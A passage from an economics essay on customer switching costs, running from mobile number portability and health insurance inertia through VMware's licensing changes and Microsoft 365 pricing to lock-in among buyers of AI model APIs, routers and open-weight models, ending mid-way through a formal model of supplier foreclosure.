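From 24 November 2003, American mobile carriers had to let customers keep their numbers when they switched. Park (2011), in *The economic impact of wireless number portability*, found that monthly prices then fell by $0.19 (0.97%) for plans with the fewest minutes, $3.64 (4.84%) for medium plans and $10.29 (6.81%) for the largest. This pattern resembles Viard's result for large contracts. In an earlier draft, Park took it as evidence that carriers had been charging more to groups with high switching costs.

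Chen, Syed Shah and Zhu (2025), in *Reducing Switching Costs to Promote Competition*, used advertised prices from the same source, covering January 2003 to June 2004. They estimated that prices fell by 5.4% on average, or about $130 over a two-year contract. This design is weaker than Viard's because every market changed on the same day, which left no comparison group. When Chen and colleagues dropped the first two months and the last month, the estimate shrank to 2.1%. Both mobile studies indicate that prices fell, but the size of the fall is uncertain.

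The carriers with the most captive customers cut their prices the most. In Dallas, Cingular had 35% of subscribers before the change and cut its average price by about 10%. T-Mobile, with 9%, raised its price by about 6%, and Verizon, with 10%, raised its price by even more. Small carriers had few captive customers to keep, and they no longer needed such large discounts to attract people from their rivals.

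Customers benefited from better service as well as lower prices. Verizon and AT&T cut their prices by almost the same percentage across the cities studied, yet Verizon, which had the best network in the data, gained 1.3 percentage points of market share, while AT&T, which had the worst, lost 4.2. Many AT&T customers had apparently put up with poor service to keep their numbers, a harm that price data would not have shown.

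Hong Kong introduced mobile number portability in March 1999, and easier switching helped the larger networks. *Price Competition with Reduced Consumer Switching Costs* (Shi, Chiang and Rhee, 2006) found that prices fell but that portability may have sped up market concentration, because calls within a network cost less than calls between networks. Suppose a call within a network costs 1 cent a minute and a call to another network costs 3 cents. A customer whose network serves 60% of the people they call pays an average of 1.8 cents a minute, while a customer whose network serves 20% pays 2.6 cents. Once people could keep their numbers, more of them moved to the bigger network.

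Portability therefore cannot protect small suppliers if customers have another reason to prefer a large one. It removes one obstacle to leaving, and customers then go wherever they get the best deal.

Lyons (2018) compared mobile prices across countries and found that number portability lowered them where switching was rapid. The right to leave is worth much less to a customer who has to wait weeks for a number to move.

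### Health insurance: when easier switching can backfire

Even when customers have almost nothing to move, habit and inattention can deter them from switching as strongly as losing a phone number would. Farrell and Klemperer cite an estimate that American households behaved as though changing their brand of breakfast cereal cost them $3.43, more than the price of any brand in the study.

Handel (2013), in *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets*, measured this kind of inertia at a large American employer. The company changed its health plans one year and made every employee choose again. In later years, anyone who did nothing stayed in the same plan, even when premium changes had made it a poor choice. New employees still had to choose, so Handel could compare them with similar colleagues who could keep their plan by doing nothing. On average, existing employees acted as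 if switching cost them about $2,000.

In Handel's model, helping employees to switch plans would make them worse off as a group. Healthier people would leave the most generous plan for cheaper ones. Those who remained would be sicker and more expensive to cover, so the premium would rise and drive out more people, a process economists call adverse selection. In his simulation, reducing inertia doubled the loss that adverse selection was already causing.

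The opposite result can happen where competing insurers have the power to raise prices. *Inertia, Market Power, and Adverse Selection in Health Insurance* modelled California's public insurance exchange, where four companies dominate, and estimated that inertia was equivalent to 44% of the average premium. In the model, removing inertia made adverse selection worse there too, but also greatly reduced insurers' power over prices. Average premiums fell by 13.2%, and the annual benefit was $902 per person. The gains were much smaller in versions without market power, or without the payments that compensate insurers for covering sicker people.

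Business software is closer to the California case, because a few sellers set their own prices and losing one customer does not usually make the others much more expensive to serve. Flat monthly fees are a partial exception when some customers use the product very heavily, because if the light users leave, the seller has to recover the cost of serving the heavy users from them alone.

### VMware: a new owner inherits captive customers

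VMware's software lets one physical server run many virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. Large organisations had built their data centres around it for years before Broadcom, a maker of chips and business software, bought the company in November 2023. Within weeks, Broadcom stopped selling perpetual licences, which a customer buys once and keeps, and stopped renewing support contracts for the perpetual licences customers already owned. To keep getting updates and technical help, customers had to subscribe, and Broadcom combined most of the products into a few large bundles.

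In the two-purchase model, these customers had made their first purchase from VMware and now faced Broadcom at the second. A change of owner weakens the seller's incentive to keep prices down to win future business. An acquirer that sees the product as mature expects few new customers, and the price it just paid VMware's shareholders reflects what it can charge existing customers.

AT&T was itself a locked-in customer by August 2024, when it sued Broadcom in a New York state court. It ran about 75,000 virtual machines on some 8,600 servers, and it argued that Broadcom was refusing to honour its contractual option to renew support. In an email in the court record, an AT&T executive complained of a proposed price increase of 1,050% in one year. Broadcom replied that the contract allowed it to discontinue the old support product, as it had done, and that AT&T had had plenty of time to prepare.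 The two companies settled in November 2024, so the court never decided whether Broadcom had to honour the option.

The British supermarket chain Tesco brought a similar claim in London in 2025, seeking at least £100 million from Broadcom and the reseller Computacenter. Tesco said it had bought perpetual licences in 2021 with a right to extend support, and that about 40,000 of its server workloads depended on the software. Both disputes are about the quality problem in the model. A perpetual licence guarantees that the customer can keep using the program, but a large company can hardly run it safely without security updates.

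Customers also challenged Broadcom's takeover of VMware in court. In July 2025 CISPE, an association of European cloud providers, asked the EU's General Court to annul the European Commission's approval, citing steep price rises, forced bundles and long minimum commitments. Broadcom rejected the allegations and pointed out that large American cloud companies help to fund the association.

Broadcom's broader defence is that subscriptions are normal in the industry and that it halved the list price of its main bundle. The price cut is compatible with the complaints. Suppose a customer used to pay $50 for the one component it needed and must now buy a bundle whose price has dropped from $700 to $350. Its bill is now seven times as high, though a company that already used everything in the bundle would save money.

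Few of the largest customers left at the first opportunity. Broadcom told investors in June 2025 that 87% of its 10,000 biggest customers had bought the main bundle. The figure overstates how satisfied they are, because it counts contracts, not how much work still runs on VMware. A company can sign for three years and use the time to move its work elsewhere. The figure also leaves out smaller customers, who have less to move.

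So many customers signed because migration takes so long. The research firm Gartner has estimated that an organisation with 2,000 or more virtual machines needs 18 to 48 months to replace VMware, at a cost of $300 to $3,000 per machine. For AT&T's 75,000 machines, that would be $22.5 million to $225 million. Because the range is so wide, a customer can't be sure that leaving would save money, which gives the supplier an advantage in bargaining. A company that starts looking for a replacement only after learning the new price will have to renew at least once, even if it decides to leave.

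### Microsoft 365: a cheaper plan that subscribers could not see

Microsoft 365 subscribers in Australia faced a smaller price increase than VMware's customers, and the dispute was over whether they knew they could avoid it. In October 2024 Microsoft added Copilot, its AI assistant, to the Personal and Family plans, which include Word and Excel. The annual price of the Personal plan rose 45%, from A$109 to A$159, and that of the Family plan rose 29%, from A$139 to A$179.

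The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Microsoft in the Federal Court in October 2025, alleging that it had misled about 2.7 million subscribers whose plans renewed automatically by telling them they had to accept the new price or cancel. Microsoft was still offering "Classic" plans without Copilot at the old price, but according to the ACCC, subscribers learned of them only if they began to cancel.

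If all 2.7 million had renewed at the higher price, they would have paid between A$108 million and A$135 million a year more, depending on the mix of plans. Their best alternative was the old plan, which Microsoft still offered, and few of them would have had to move any files to switch to it. Almost the only barrier was that they didn't know they could keep the old plan. That barrier was easy for Microsoft to create, and one sentence in an email would have removed it.

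Subscriptions renewed automatically, so doing nothing meant staying, as it did at the employer Handel studied. Bundling made the choice harder, because subscribers could not easily tell how much of the extra A$50 paid for the assistant and how much was a higher price for Word.

In early November 2025, less than two weeks after the ACCC sued, Microsoft apologised for not having been clearer. It emailed the affected subscribers about the Classic plans and offered to refund the difference to those who switched to one. Subscribers could get the refund without waiting for a judgment, but they had to act to receive it, and those who had overlooked the first email were the most likely to overlook the second. The offer did not settle the ACCC's claim that Microsoft had broken consumer law.

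The ACCC did not need competition law, because its case rested on a ban on misleading consumers. That ban works well when a seller has hidden a cheaper option, but it would not have helped AT&T, which already understood its position.

### Does AI make it cheap to leave?

If AI can rewrite a company's software in days, switching costs should fall sharply. The best evidence for this is *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), in which Jarred Sumner describes converting Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The conversion covered about 535,000 lines of code and took 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's model Claude. A project of that size would once have taken a team many months, and few companies would have thought it worth attempting.

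The circumstances were favourable. Sumner had created Bun and knew its code thoroughly, and Anthropic, which bought Bun in late 2025, had an obvious interest in a good result. More importantly, Sumner had all the source code and the right to change it. Anyone could also check the new program exactly against the old one by running both and comparing the results.

A customer leaving VMware has none of these advantages. It doesn't have VMware's source code and has no use for a copy in another language. It needs to move thousands of running machines to a different product without stopping the tills or the phone network. AI can help by translating configuration files, rewriting the scripts that start and monitor the machines, and working out which systems depend on which. Those tasks are a real part of the cost, and may well be the part that frightened customers most, but the customer must then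 move each system and check that it still works, which takes a long time.

Toll-free numbers offer a useful comparison, because there too a technical change removed one large obstacle all at once. Viard noted that customers still had to negotiate a new contract, run two systems side by side during the changeover, and replace whatever they had built up with the old carrier. A code rewrite leaves the same costs in place and several others besides:

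- The old contract may have years to run, and leaving early may forfeit a volume discount.
- Records have to come out of the old system complete and in a form that the new one can use, which the supplier may not make easy.
- Other companies' products may come with support only on the old platform, and regulated businesses may need fresh approval for the new one.
- Staff have to learn the new system, including how it fails.
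- Somebody has to take responsibility if it breaks on the first night.

Farrell and Klemperer distinguish between transaction costs, which a customer incurs every time it switches, and learning costs, which it incurs once for each supplier. AI mainly reduces transaction costs. A company that has already learned to use two suppliers can switch between them without incurring the learning costs again, so some customers have reason to give part of their work to a rival even when the rival is slightly worse.

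The total saving can be small even when AI makes rewriting code almost free. Suppose the law firm from the earlier example would need $120,000 to change its AI assistant, a quarter of it for code, and AI cuts that quarter by nine-tenths. The cost of switching falls to $93,000, and the most the provider can add to its yearly price falls from $40,000 to $31,000. The same tools could remove most of the cost for a company whose main obstacle is a large body of custom code that it owns.

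Cheaper migration can also help customers who never move. AT&T lowered its toll-free prices before companies could take their numbers to another carrier, because it knew they soon would be able to. A software supplier has the same reason to hold its price down if it believes a customer could leave within months. The customer can make that more believable by moving one real system to a rival before the renewal date.

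## Buying access to models: how easily do firms change supplier?

Redirecting a request from one AI model to another can take a line or two of code, whereas replacing VMware can take years. Companies that build AI into their own products usually rent a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. They buy no equipment, and they can stop whenever they like unless they have committed to a certain volume in return for a discount. The connection itself therefore creates little lock-in, but most firms in the best available data sent nearly all their requests to one model, and many customers paid several times the price of a rival that scored higher on standard tests.

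### Paying by the token

Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. They quote one price per million tokens for the text a customer sends (input) and another for the text the model writes (output). Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that output typically cost three times as much as input. When a model reasons before answering, providers also charge for the reasoning. Text that a customer sends repeatedly, such as a long set of standing instructions, costs much less after the first time because the provider keeps a processed copy.

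Suppose the law firm's assistant reads 40,000 tokens of contract and instructions and writes a 2,000-token report. At the July 2026 prices listed in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), the review would cost 50 cents on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. It would cost 15 cents on Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and about 6.5 cents on GLM-5.2, from its rival Zhipu AI.

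These figures wrongly assume that every model uses the same number of tokens for the same work. Kimi K3's token prices were 50–60% of those of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but running the same set of tests on it cost only 29% less because its answers were unusually long. It was also half as fast. A customer therefore has to run its own work on both models to find out how much it would save, and this testing is part of the cost of switching.

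A public price list gives dependent customers some protection, much as the single-price rule did for AT&T's toll-free customers. Demirer and colleagues found that most closed models, whose developers keep the trained parameters private, stayed at their launch price for as long as they were on sale. Their successors often launched at the same price. Over two years, however, the lowest price for a model as capable as GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 1,000. A customer that stays on an old closed model can therefore pay far more than the market price even if its provider never raises prices. List prices also exclude the prices that large customers negotiate privately.

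### What a move involves

When a firm changes supplier, changing the connection is easy. Taboga lists many of the harder parts: accumulated conversations, links to other software with their credentials and permissions, prompt libraries, and tests tuned to one model's behaviour. The table applies this list to the law firm and adds what a router would do for it.

| What the firm has | What a new model requires | Does a router help? |
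|---|---|---|
| Connection, account and bill | New code, a new contract and another invoice | Yes, one of each covers every model |
| Prompts | Rewriting instructions that suit the old model's habits | No |
| Tests | Running them again and replacing those that assume the old model's style | A little, by sending one test to several models |
| Links to document stores and other tools | Checking that the new model uses them correctly, and renewing permissions | Partly, by standardising requests |
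| Fine-tuned version | Training another model on the same examples | No |
| Stored conversations and files | Exporting them, if the old provider allows it | No |
| Security and legal approval | Reviewing where data goes and who is liable | No, and the router needs approval too |

Most of these costs are the same whether the firm reviews a hundred contracts a year or a million, while the saving from switching grows with use. If an open-weight model does the work equally well for 87% less and switching costs $120,000, a firm with three years of use ahead saves money only if it now spends more than about $46,000 a year on tokens. A few weeks of testing can therefore be enough to lock in a small customer, though it would be a minor expense for a large one. The pattern was different with toll-free numbers, where bigger customers had more to lose by leaving.

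Heavy users sometimes change supplier. Taboga cites a report that the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek to save several million dollars. AI tools that rewrite code can make it cheaper to adapt the connection and the prompts to a new supplier, but they help less with getting approvals.

### How many models firms use

The best evidence on whether firms use more than one model comes from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, which recorded how much each business customer used each model from July 2023 to June 2025. Demirer and colleagues, two of whom work at Microsoft, counted the models each firm used in a month. In mid-2023, more than 75% of firms used only one. Two years later, the share was still slightly above 50%.

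In June 2025, most firms that used several models sent more than 90% of their tokens to one of them, although a substantial minority sent at least 15% to a second. Demirer and colleagues conclude that most firms were trying out alternatives rather than dividing their work among models. That is a reasonable reading, but a firm that has tested a second model on real tasks has already done some of the work of switching, so even a 5% share of usage can considerably improve its bargaining position.

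A more serious limit is that the data count models, not suppliers. Almost all the widely used models on Azure at the time came from OpenAI. A firm that used a large OpenAI model for hard questions and a small one for easy questions would count as multi-homing despite depending on one company, while a firm that used OpenAI through Azure and Claude through Amazon would appear to use one model. The figures therefore can't show how many firms had a second supplier ready.

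The version in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* (2026), by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, relies on data from OpenRouter, the largest router, and no longer uses the Azure records. Its abstract still includes the findings on prices, turnover and variety, but not the one on multi-homing. The December 2025 working paper remains the source for the multi-homing result.

### Why new leaders don't prove that customers switch

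Market leadership on OpenRouter changed quickly during 2025. Anthropic peaked at half of all tokens early in the year, Google passed 40% around midyear, and xAI took share from both after late August. None of December's ten most-used models existed in February.

Customers seem to have switched models freely, but much of this switching was between models from the same supplier. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed.

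A new model can also take the lead through market growth, without any customers leaving the old leader. xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 gained a huge share within a week of its release, helped by free access in a popular coding app. Use of the other leading models continued on its earlier trend, so their existing customers could have been completely locked in.

The number of suppliers overstates how much choice a buyer has for a particular job. OpenRouter had listed models from 85 developers by December 2025, but only ten of them sold closed models. For programming, health and marketing, usage was about as concentrated as if two or three companies had split it equally.

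### The cheaper models that most customers passed over

Open-weight models were far cheaper throughout. Demirer and colleagues compared 152 models using an index of eight ability tests, and estimated that an open-weight model cost 87% less than a closed one with the same score (they round this to 90%). The paper's introduction says open-weight models' share of tokens was consistently below 30%, but its detailed figures show the share rising from 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then falling back to 25% by December.

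Other studies of the same platform report different open-weight shares. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) put the share at about a third in late 2025. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found an average of 21% between May and September. The shares probably differ because the studies treat free requests and classify models differently. In all three studies, closed models kept most of the traffic despite a large price difference.

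Nagle and Yue estimated how much users could have saved by switching from closed models to open-weight ones. For each week of summer 2025, they took every closed model in use and looked for an open-weight model that scored higher on a given test and cost less. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, for example, scored 0.67 on a set of graduate-level science questions and cost $2.00 per million tokens. Alibaba's Qwen 235B scored 0.75 and cost $0.18, yet GPT-4.1 was used far more. For each match, they assumed that all the closed model's traffic moved to the open-weight model and added up the savings.

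Customers would have spent about 71% less. Nagle and Yue applied that percentage to an estimated $35.1 billion for the whole market in 2025, which gave forgone savings of $24.8 billion. Other assumptions gave totals from $20 billion to $48 billion. The percentage is based on observed prices and usage, but the dollar total is much less certain because OpenRouter's annual sales, about $182 million, were roughly half a percent of the assumed market.

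Calling the whole sum a saving also assumes that customers care only about price and one test score. The simulation doesn't deduct the cost of moving. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that customers may value other things, and describe the figure as a measure of everything that price and test scores leave out. Some of it may reflect better quality or having a supplier the customer can sue, and the rest may reflect switching costs or customers who never looked for alternatives. They also note that some customers could have saved by moving to a newer closed model, quite possibly from the same supplier.

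### The fall to 23%

By July 2026 the picture on OpenRouter had changed. Taboga estimates the share of tokens that went to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI:

| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Closed models of the four US labs (trillion tokens) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

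In six months the four labs' share fell by almost two-thirds, while their traffic nearly tripled. They received 8.6 trillion of the 50.5 trillion tokens added to weekly traffic, or 17%. Most new work therefore went to other models, but the totals don't show how much existing work moved too. The remaining 77% of total traffic at the end of the period also includes closed models from other companies and the four labs' own open-weight models.

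A model's share of tokens can also differ widely from its share of spending. In summer 2025, closed models on OpenRouter cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open-weight ones $0.23. If those prices still applied, and every other model cost as little as an open-weight one, 23% of the tokens at the closed-model price would bring in about 71% of the money. The fall in token share is still strong evidence that the leading labs had not locked up this part of the market. Developers starting something new now normally chose a cheaper supplier.

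OpenRouter's customers are unusual, however. Many are young companies and app developers that chose a router because they wanted to try several models. Nagle and Yue estimate that the platform handled about 1% of the market or less. Its data exclude open-weight models that companies run themselves and large firms that contract directly with a provider for security reasons. Nagle and Yue argue that the bias toward customers who like to experiment strengthens their result, since even these customers mostly stayed with closed models. The same bias makes the July 2026 figure a weaker guide to other customers, such as a bank with a year-long approval process, which could be as dependent on its provider as before.

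### Quality, habit or lock-in?

A customer that stays with an expensive model may be trapped, inattentive or satisfied. Aubakirova and colleagues, who work for OpenRouter and its investor Andreessen Horowitz, grouped users by the month they first used a model and checked how many were still active later. About 40% of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using it in the fifth month. Later groups left much faster. The researchers favour a version of lock-in as the explanation, in which the early users had found the first model able to do a particular job, built their systems around it, and had little reason to rebuild.

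The figures fit other explanations at least as well. The early users may have stayed because the model was the best for their work. The count tracks individual models, so a user who upgraded to Anthropic's next model would count as having left. Some DeepSeek users left and returned a month or two later, which suggests that they tried alternatives and preferred DeepSeek. Leaving was evidently easy for them. The same study refers to "low switching friction" when it explains how quickly new open-weight models gained users.

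Standard tests also miss much of what a business pays for. The law firm may care whether a model flags ambiguous clauses, follows the house style, and makes consistent judgements from day to day. A model can be better at all of these even if it scores lower on science questions. Demirer and colleagues found that different models led in different kinds of work, and that many customers kept using Claude 3.7 after Claude 4 had scored higher on the usual tests.

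Better data could separate these explanations. Handel's comparison of existing and new customers would work well here. Suppose 80% of existing customers use a certain closed model. If 80% of new customers with similar work choose it too, they probably think it is better. If only 50% do, the 30-point gap is a rough measure of how many existing customers stay because moving is costly or because they haven't looked at alternatives.

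A second test is to see what customers do when a provider withdraws a model. They have to test a replacement anyway, so considering a rival takes less extra effort than usual. If many then leave for a supplier they could have chosen months earlier, something other than quality had been keeping them. Researchers would need records of each firm's use of all its suppliers, which neither Azure nor OpenRouter can provide alone. A single company can more easily check whether quality keeps it with its supplier, by giving staff unlabelled outputs from two models and asking which they prefer.

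### What a router can and cannot replace

OpenRouter charges customers 5.5% on the credit they buy, or about 5% of the usual price of each request if they use their own account with a model provider. It can send a request to a second model if the first is unavailable. A firm that buys $60,000 of credit a year pays a fee of $3,300 and gets working connections to alternative suppliers, which is cheap insurance against an outage or a sudden cut-off.

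But unless the firm has prompts and tests for the second model, the router will return an answer from a model nobody at the firm has checked. That may be acceptable for casual summaries but not for court filings.

Routers work best when several companies sell the same model. With a closed model, switching between sellers protects customers when one has a technical failure, but it rarely gets them a lower price. Anthropic, Amazon and Google, for example, all charge the same for Claude. Open-weight models attract more competition among hosts, the companies that run a model on their own hardware and sell access to it. Nagle and Yue found 16 hosts for DeepSeek-V3, compared with two for OpenAI's GPT-5.

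Hosts of the same open-weight model can differ in speed, price and output. In Demirer and colleagues' data, about one host in seven took more than five times as long to start answering as the fastest host of that model. Prices for the same model also varied widely. A host may limit how much text the model can take in at once, or store the parameters with less numerical precision, which saves memory but can alter the answers. OpenRouter normally spreads requests among hosts according to price, so a customer with strict requirements would do better to choose particular hosts and test each one.

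Even when hosts offer the same model through the same interface, customers respond only moderately to price. Demirer and colleagues estimate that a host that cuts its price by 10% gains about 11% more traffic in the short run. If customers cared only about price and switched freely, the gain would probably be much larger. Some of it may also come from the router's automatic choices.

Even a model whose parameters are published may have only one host. In late 2025, 137 of the open-weight models on OpenRouter had a single host, and 14 had ten or more. A customer that picks an obscure model for its low price may have to run the model itself if the host stops offering it.

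### How an open-weight model limits a closed provider's price

A good open-weight model can protect even customers who never use it, by limiting what their current provider can charge. The most a dependent customer will pay that provider each year is the yearly cost of a hosted open-weight model, plus the cost of that model's extra mistakes, plus the switching cost spread over the remaining years. If a closed rival offers a better deal, that offer sets the limit instead.

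Suppose that when the law firm chose its provider, the best open-weight model would have cost $70,000 a year, made up of $10,000 to use it and $60,000 for extra checking. A closed model was cheaper at $60,000. Once the firm depends on that model, the provider can charge up to $100,000 a year, because switching to an equally good closed model would cost $60,000 plus $40,000 a year for the move. Then a better open-weight model comes out, which reduces the cost of extra checking to $25,000. The table shows the result in thousands of dollars a year.

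| Situation | Hosting | Extra checking | Moving | Most the provider can charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak open-weight model | 10 | 60 | 40 | 100 (set by closed rival) |
| Better open-weight model | 10 | 25 | 40 | 75 |
| Hosts treble their prices | 30 | 25 | 40 | 95 |
| Firm has already tested the model, so moving costs $30,000 in all | 10 | 25 | 10 | 45 |
| Clients forbid the model | – | – | – | 100 (set by closed rival) |

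Downloadable models limit how far a provider can exploit a firm's dependence, especially if the firm has already prepared to switch. This limit is more durable than a rival's discount because the developer cannot recall copies that others have downloaded, and hosts compete to run them.

How soon open-weight models limit a closed provider's prices depends on how far behind they are in ability. Nagle and Yue measured how long open-weight models took to match the best closed model on graduate-level science questions. The average fell from 27 weeks in early 2024 to 13 weeks in early 2025. This suggests that a provider with the newest model has a few months before an open-weight model limits its price. Competition from open-weight models therefore gives little protection to customers who always need the newest model, and much more to those whose work an older model can do.

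The law firm would also need a specialist host with enough hardware to run Kimi K3. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each, far more than any single AI chip can hold. Days after the model's release, Moonshot AI had to stop taking new subscribers because it lacked computing capacity. If many customers left a closed provider at once, hosts could also run short of capacity and charge more.

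DeepSeek R1's licence allows free copying and broad reuse, so a customer can keep running the model whatever DeepSeek does next. But Taboga points out that companies release open models for strategic reasons after expensive training runs, and a company whose strategy changes can stop releasing them. Switching to a model that nobody updates becomes less useful as closed models improve.

Some customers cannot use many of the available open-weight models because they are Chinese. Nagle and Yue found that the most powerful open-weight models of 2025 came mainly from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Australia banned DeepSeek products from federal government systems in February 2025, and the Czech government adopted a similar restriction that July. A bill to keep such models out of US federal agencies had not passed by August 2026. A company that runs the parameters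 on its own machines sends no prompts to China, but it still has to check the model for faults or biases, and its clients may refuse the model anyway. OpenAI, Google and Nvidia also publish open-weight models. The best alternative for a bank or a defence contractor is the strongest model it is allowed to use, which may not be the strongest overall.

### Stripe buys the router

A company that uses a router to avoid depending on a model provider may come to depend on the router. This risk became more pressing on 19 August 2026, when the payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter, one such router. Reports put the price at more than $7 billion (Forrester, *Stripe Is Acquiring OpenRouter To Control The AI Consumption Layer*) or $8 billion (Albergotti, 2026, *Stripe agrees to acquire OpenRouter for $8 billion*). Stripe announced on 10 November that it had completed the purchase, according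 to FinWave Japan's *Stripe、AIモデル選択基盤「OpenRouter」の買収を完了、収益とコスト最適化を支援* (2026).

Forrester calls the router a "strategic control point" because companies use it to find, choose, measure and pay for models. Albergotti suggests that routing could instead become a commodity, with many sellers and thin margins. Albergotti's view is more convincing for a customer that uses only the basic connection. Suppose the law firm spends $60,000 a year on models through a router that charges 5.5%, and moving to a similar router would take $5,000 of a programmer's time. Over three years, the firm would accept a fee of up to about 8.3% before leaving, which would add less than $1,700 a year to its bill.

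A firm becomes more dependent as it relies on the service for more tasks. It might let the router choose a model for each request, keep its usage records there, and have Stripe bill the firm's clients for the tokens they use. Stripe says the purpose of the deal is to let companies manage their AI revenue and spending in one place. A firm that left would then have to rebuild its billing system as well as its connection to the models.

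Customers would find steering harder to detect than a higher fee. Whoever sets the router's defaults holds a residual control right over every request where the customer hasn't named a model or host. A small change to those defaults could favour a provider that pays for placement, and customers might notice only a slight drop in quality. OpenRouter (2026) has promised that its routing will follow "what's best for you, the user" and that no parent company will influence it. It has a reputational reason to keep that promise, since neutrality is much of what it sells. But the promise appears in a blog post, and a customer would need it in a contract to enforce it.

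Customers can keep most of the benefit of a router with less of the risk. OpenRouter lets them choose the host themselves instead of relying on the default settings. It also lets them use their own accounts with model providers, so they already have a direct relationship if they drop the router. A firm that has these accounts and stores its prompts, test results and usage records on its own systems would have little to rebuild besides the connection.

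## Windsurf and Cursor: when the supplier is also a competitor

A company that builds a product on a rented AI model may have to compete with a similar product from the model's owner. The owner then has a reason to treat the company badly even if it pays every bill. Economists use the term foreclosure when a supplier refuses, delays or degrades something that a rival further down the supply chain needs, in order to weaken that rival or drive it out of the market. In a hold-up, by contrast, the supplier wants better terms and needs the customer to keep buying.

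Makers of AI coding tools faced this problem early. Several had built products on Anthropic's Claude models before Anthropic launched its own coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025.

### Windsurf loses Claude

Windsurf, formerly Codeium, sold a code editor in which programmers could ask an AI model to write or change code. It offered models from several companies and recommended Claude. By April 2025 it had annual revenue of $100 million, and reports that spring said OpenAI would buy it for about $3 billion.

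In early June, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Windsurf had less than a week's notice, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). It could still buy some Claude capacity through other companies, but not enough to meet demand. So it stopped offering these models to free users and people trying its paid plan, unless they connected their own Anthropic accounts and paid Anthropic directly. It also lowered its price for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to give users another option.

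The trouble had begun in May, when Anthropic released Claude 4 without giving Windsurf direct access. Cursor, Cognition's Devin and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot, which are also coding tools, had direct access at launch. Windsurf's users could reach Claude 4 through their own accounts, but Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic (update)* (2025) reports complaints that this was more expensive and less convenient.

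Windsurf said it had always been willing to pay for the capacity, and warned that Anthropic's conduct would harm others in the industry. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan explained the decision by saying that it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", and that Anthropic was short of computing capacity and wanted to keep it for lasting customers.

The shortage alone doesn't explain why Windsurf, rather than Cursor, had to go without Claude. Kaplan's other reason does, and later events support it. OpenAI's purchase fell through in July 2025. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and some of its researchers in a deal worth about $2.4 billion, and Cognition bought the rest of the company. Windsurf then regained access to the latest Claude models, even though its new owner also competed with Claude Code.

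### When it pays to refuse a customer

Suppose a toolmaker pays a model supplier $100 million a year, of which $40 million is profit. The toolmaker has 500,000 subscribers, and the supplier would earn $200 a year from each one who switched to the supplier's own coding tool. The supplier would gain from cutting off the toolmaker only if more than 200,000 subscribers, or 40%, switched. If the toolmaker can replace the model within days, perhaps 10% will switch, and the supplier would gain $10 million a year but lose $40 million.

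If computing capacity is short and other customers are waiting to buy it at the same price, the supplier loses nothing by refusing the toolmaker, and it gains every subscriber who moves to its own product. Kaplan's two reasons, scarcity and rivalry, therefore reinforce each other.

Anthropic probably cut off Windsurf to avoid helping OpenAI, a rival in models as well as in coding tools. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) stresses that Anthropic was also building up Claude Code and selling it to the same developers as Windsurf. But foreclosure on behalf of Claude Code doesn't fit the case well. Cutting off Windsurf would have achieved little for Claude Code while Anthropic supplied Cursor and GitHub Copilot, since unhappy Windsurf users could have moved to one of those. Hold-up is also a poor description, because Windsurf was offering to pay.

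A refusal also does less damage when good substitutes exist. Brookings notes that by early 2026 OpenAI and Google had coding models about as capable as Anthropic's, and that Chinese open-weight models gave customers another option if they were cut off. Customers do switch between models. The Information's *Anthropic's Margin is OpenAI's Opportunity* reports that Anthropic's models did 57% of the coding work at the software firm Rippling in May 2026 and OpenAI's did 16%, and that the positions have since reversed. Switching was harder for Windsurf because its users wanted Claude in particular, and it had only days to change their minds.

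### A model of worse service

A supplier can also keep selling to a rival but serve it badly. *The Inference Bottleneck* models one supplier that rents its AI model to several app makers and also sells its own app. It treats an app's quality as a weighted average of the supplier's service (speed, reliability and how much text the AI model can take in) and the app maker's own work.

The supplier sets an access fee and chooses the level of service for its own app and for its rivals, which are all alike. The rivals see these terms and decide whether to enter the market. Users then choose among the apps by quality and price. The supplier gives its own app better service if

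α × *m* × *S* × [(1 − *S*) + *s*] > *p* × ρ × η / *q*

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| α | Weight of the supplier's service in an app's quality | 0.75 |
| *m* | Supplier's profit on each user of its own app | 5/3 |
| *S* | Market share of the supplier's app | 0.4 |
| *s* | Market share of each rival | 0.2 |
| *p* | Access fee that each rival pays | 0.2 |
| ρ | Chance that a rival enters | 0.6 |
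| η | Percentage rise in that chance when service improves by 1% | 0.5 |
| *q* | Level of service that rivals get | 0.2 |

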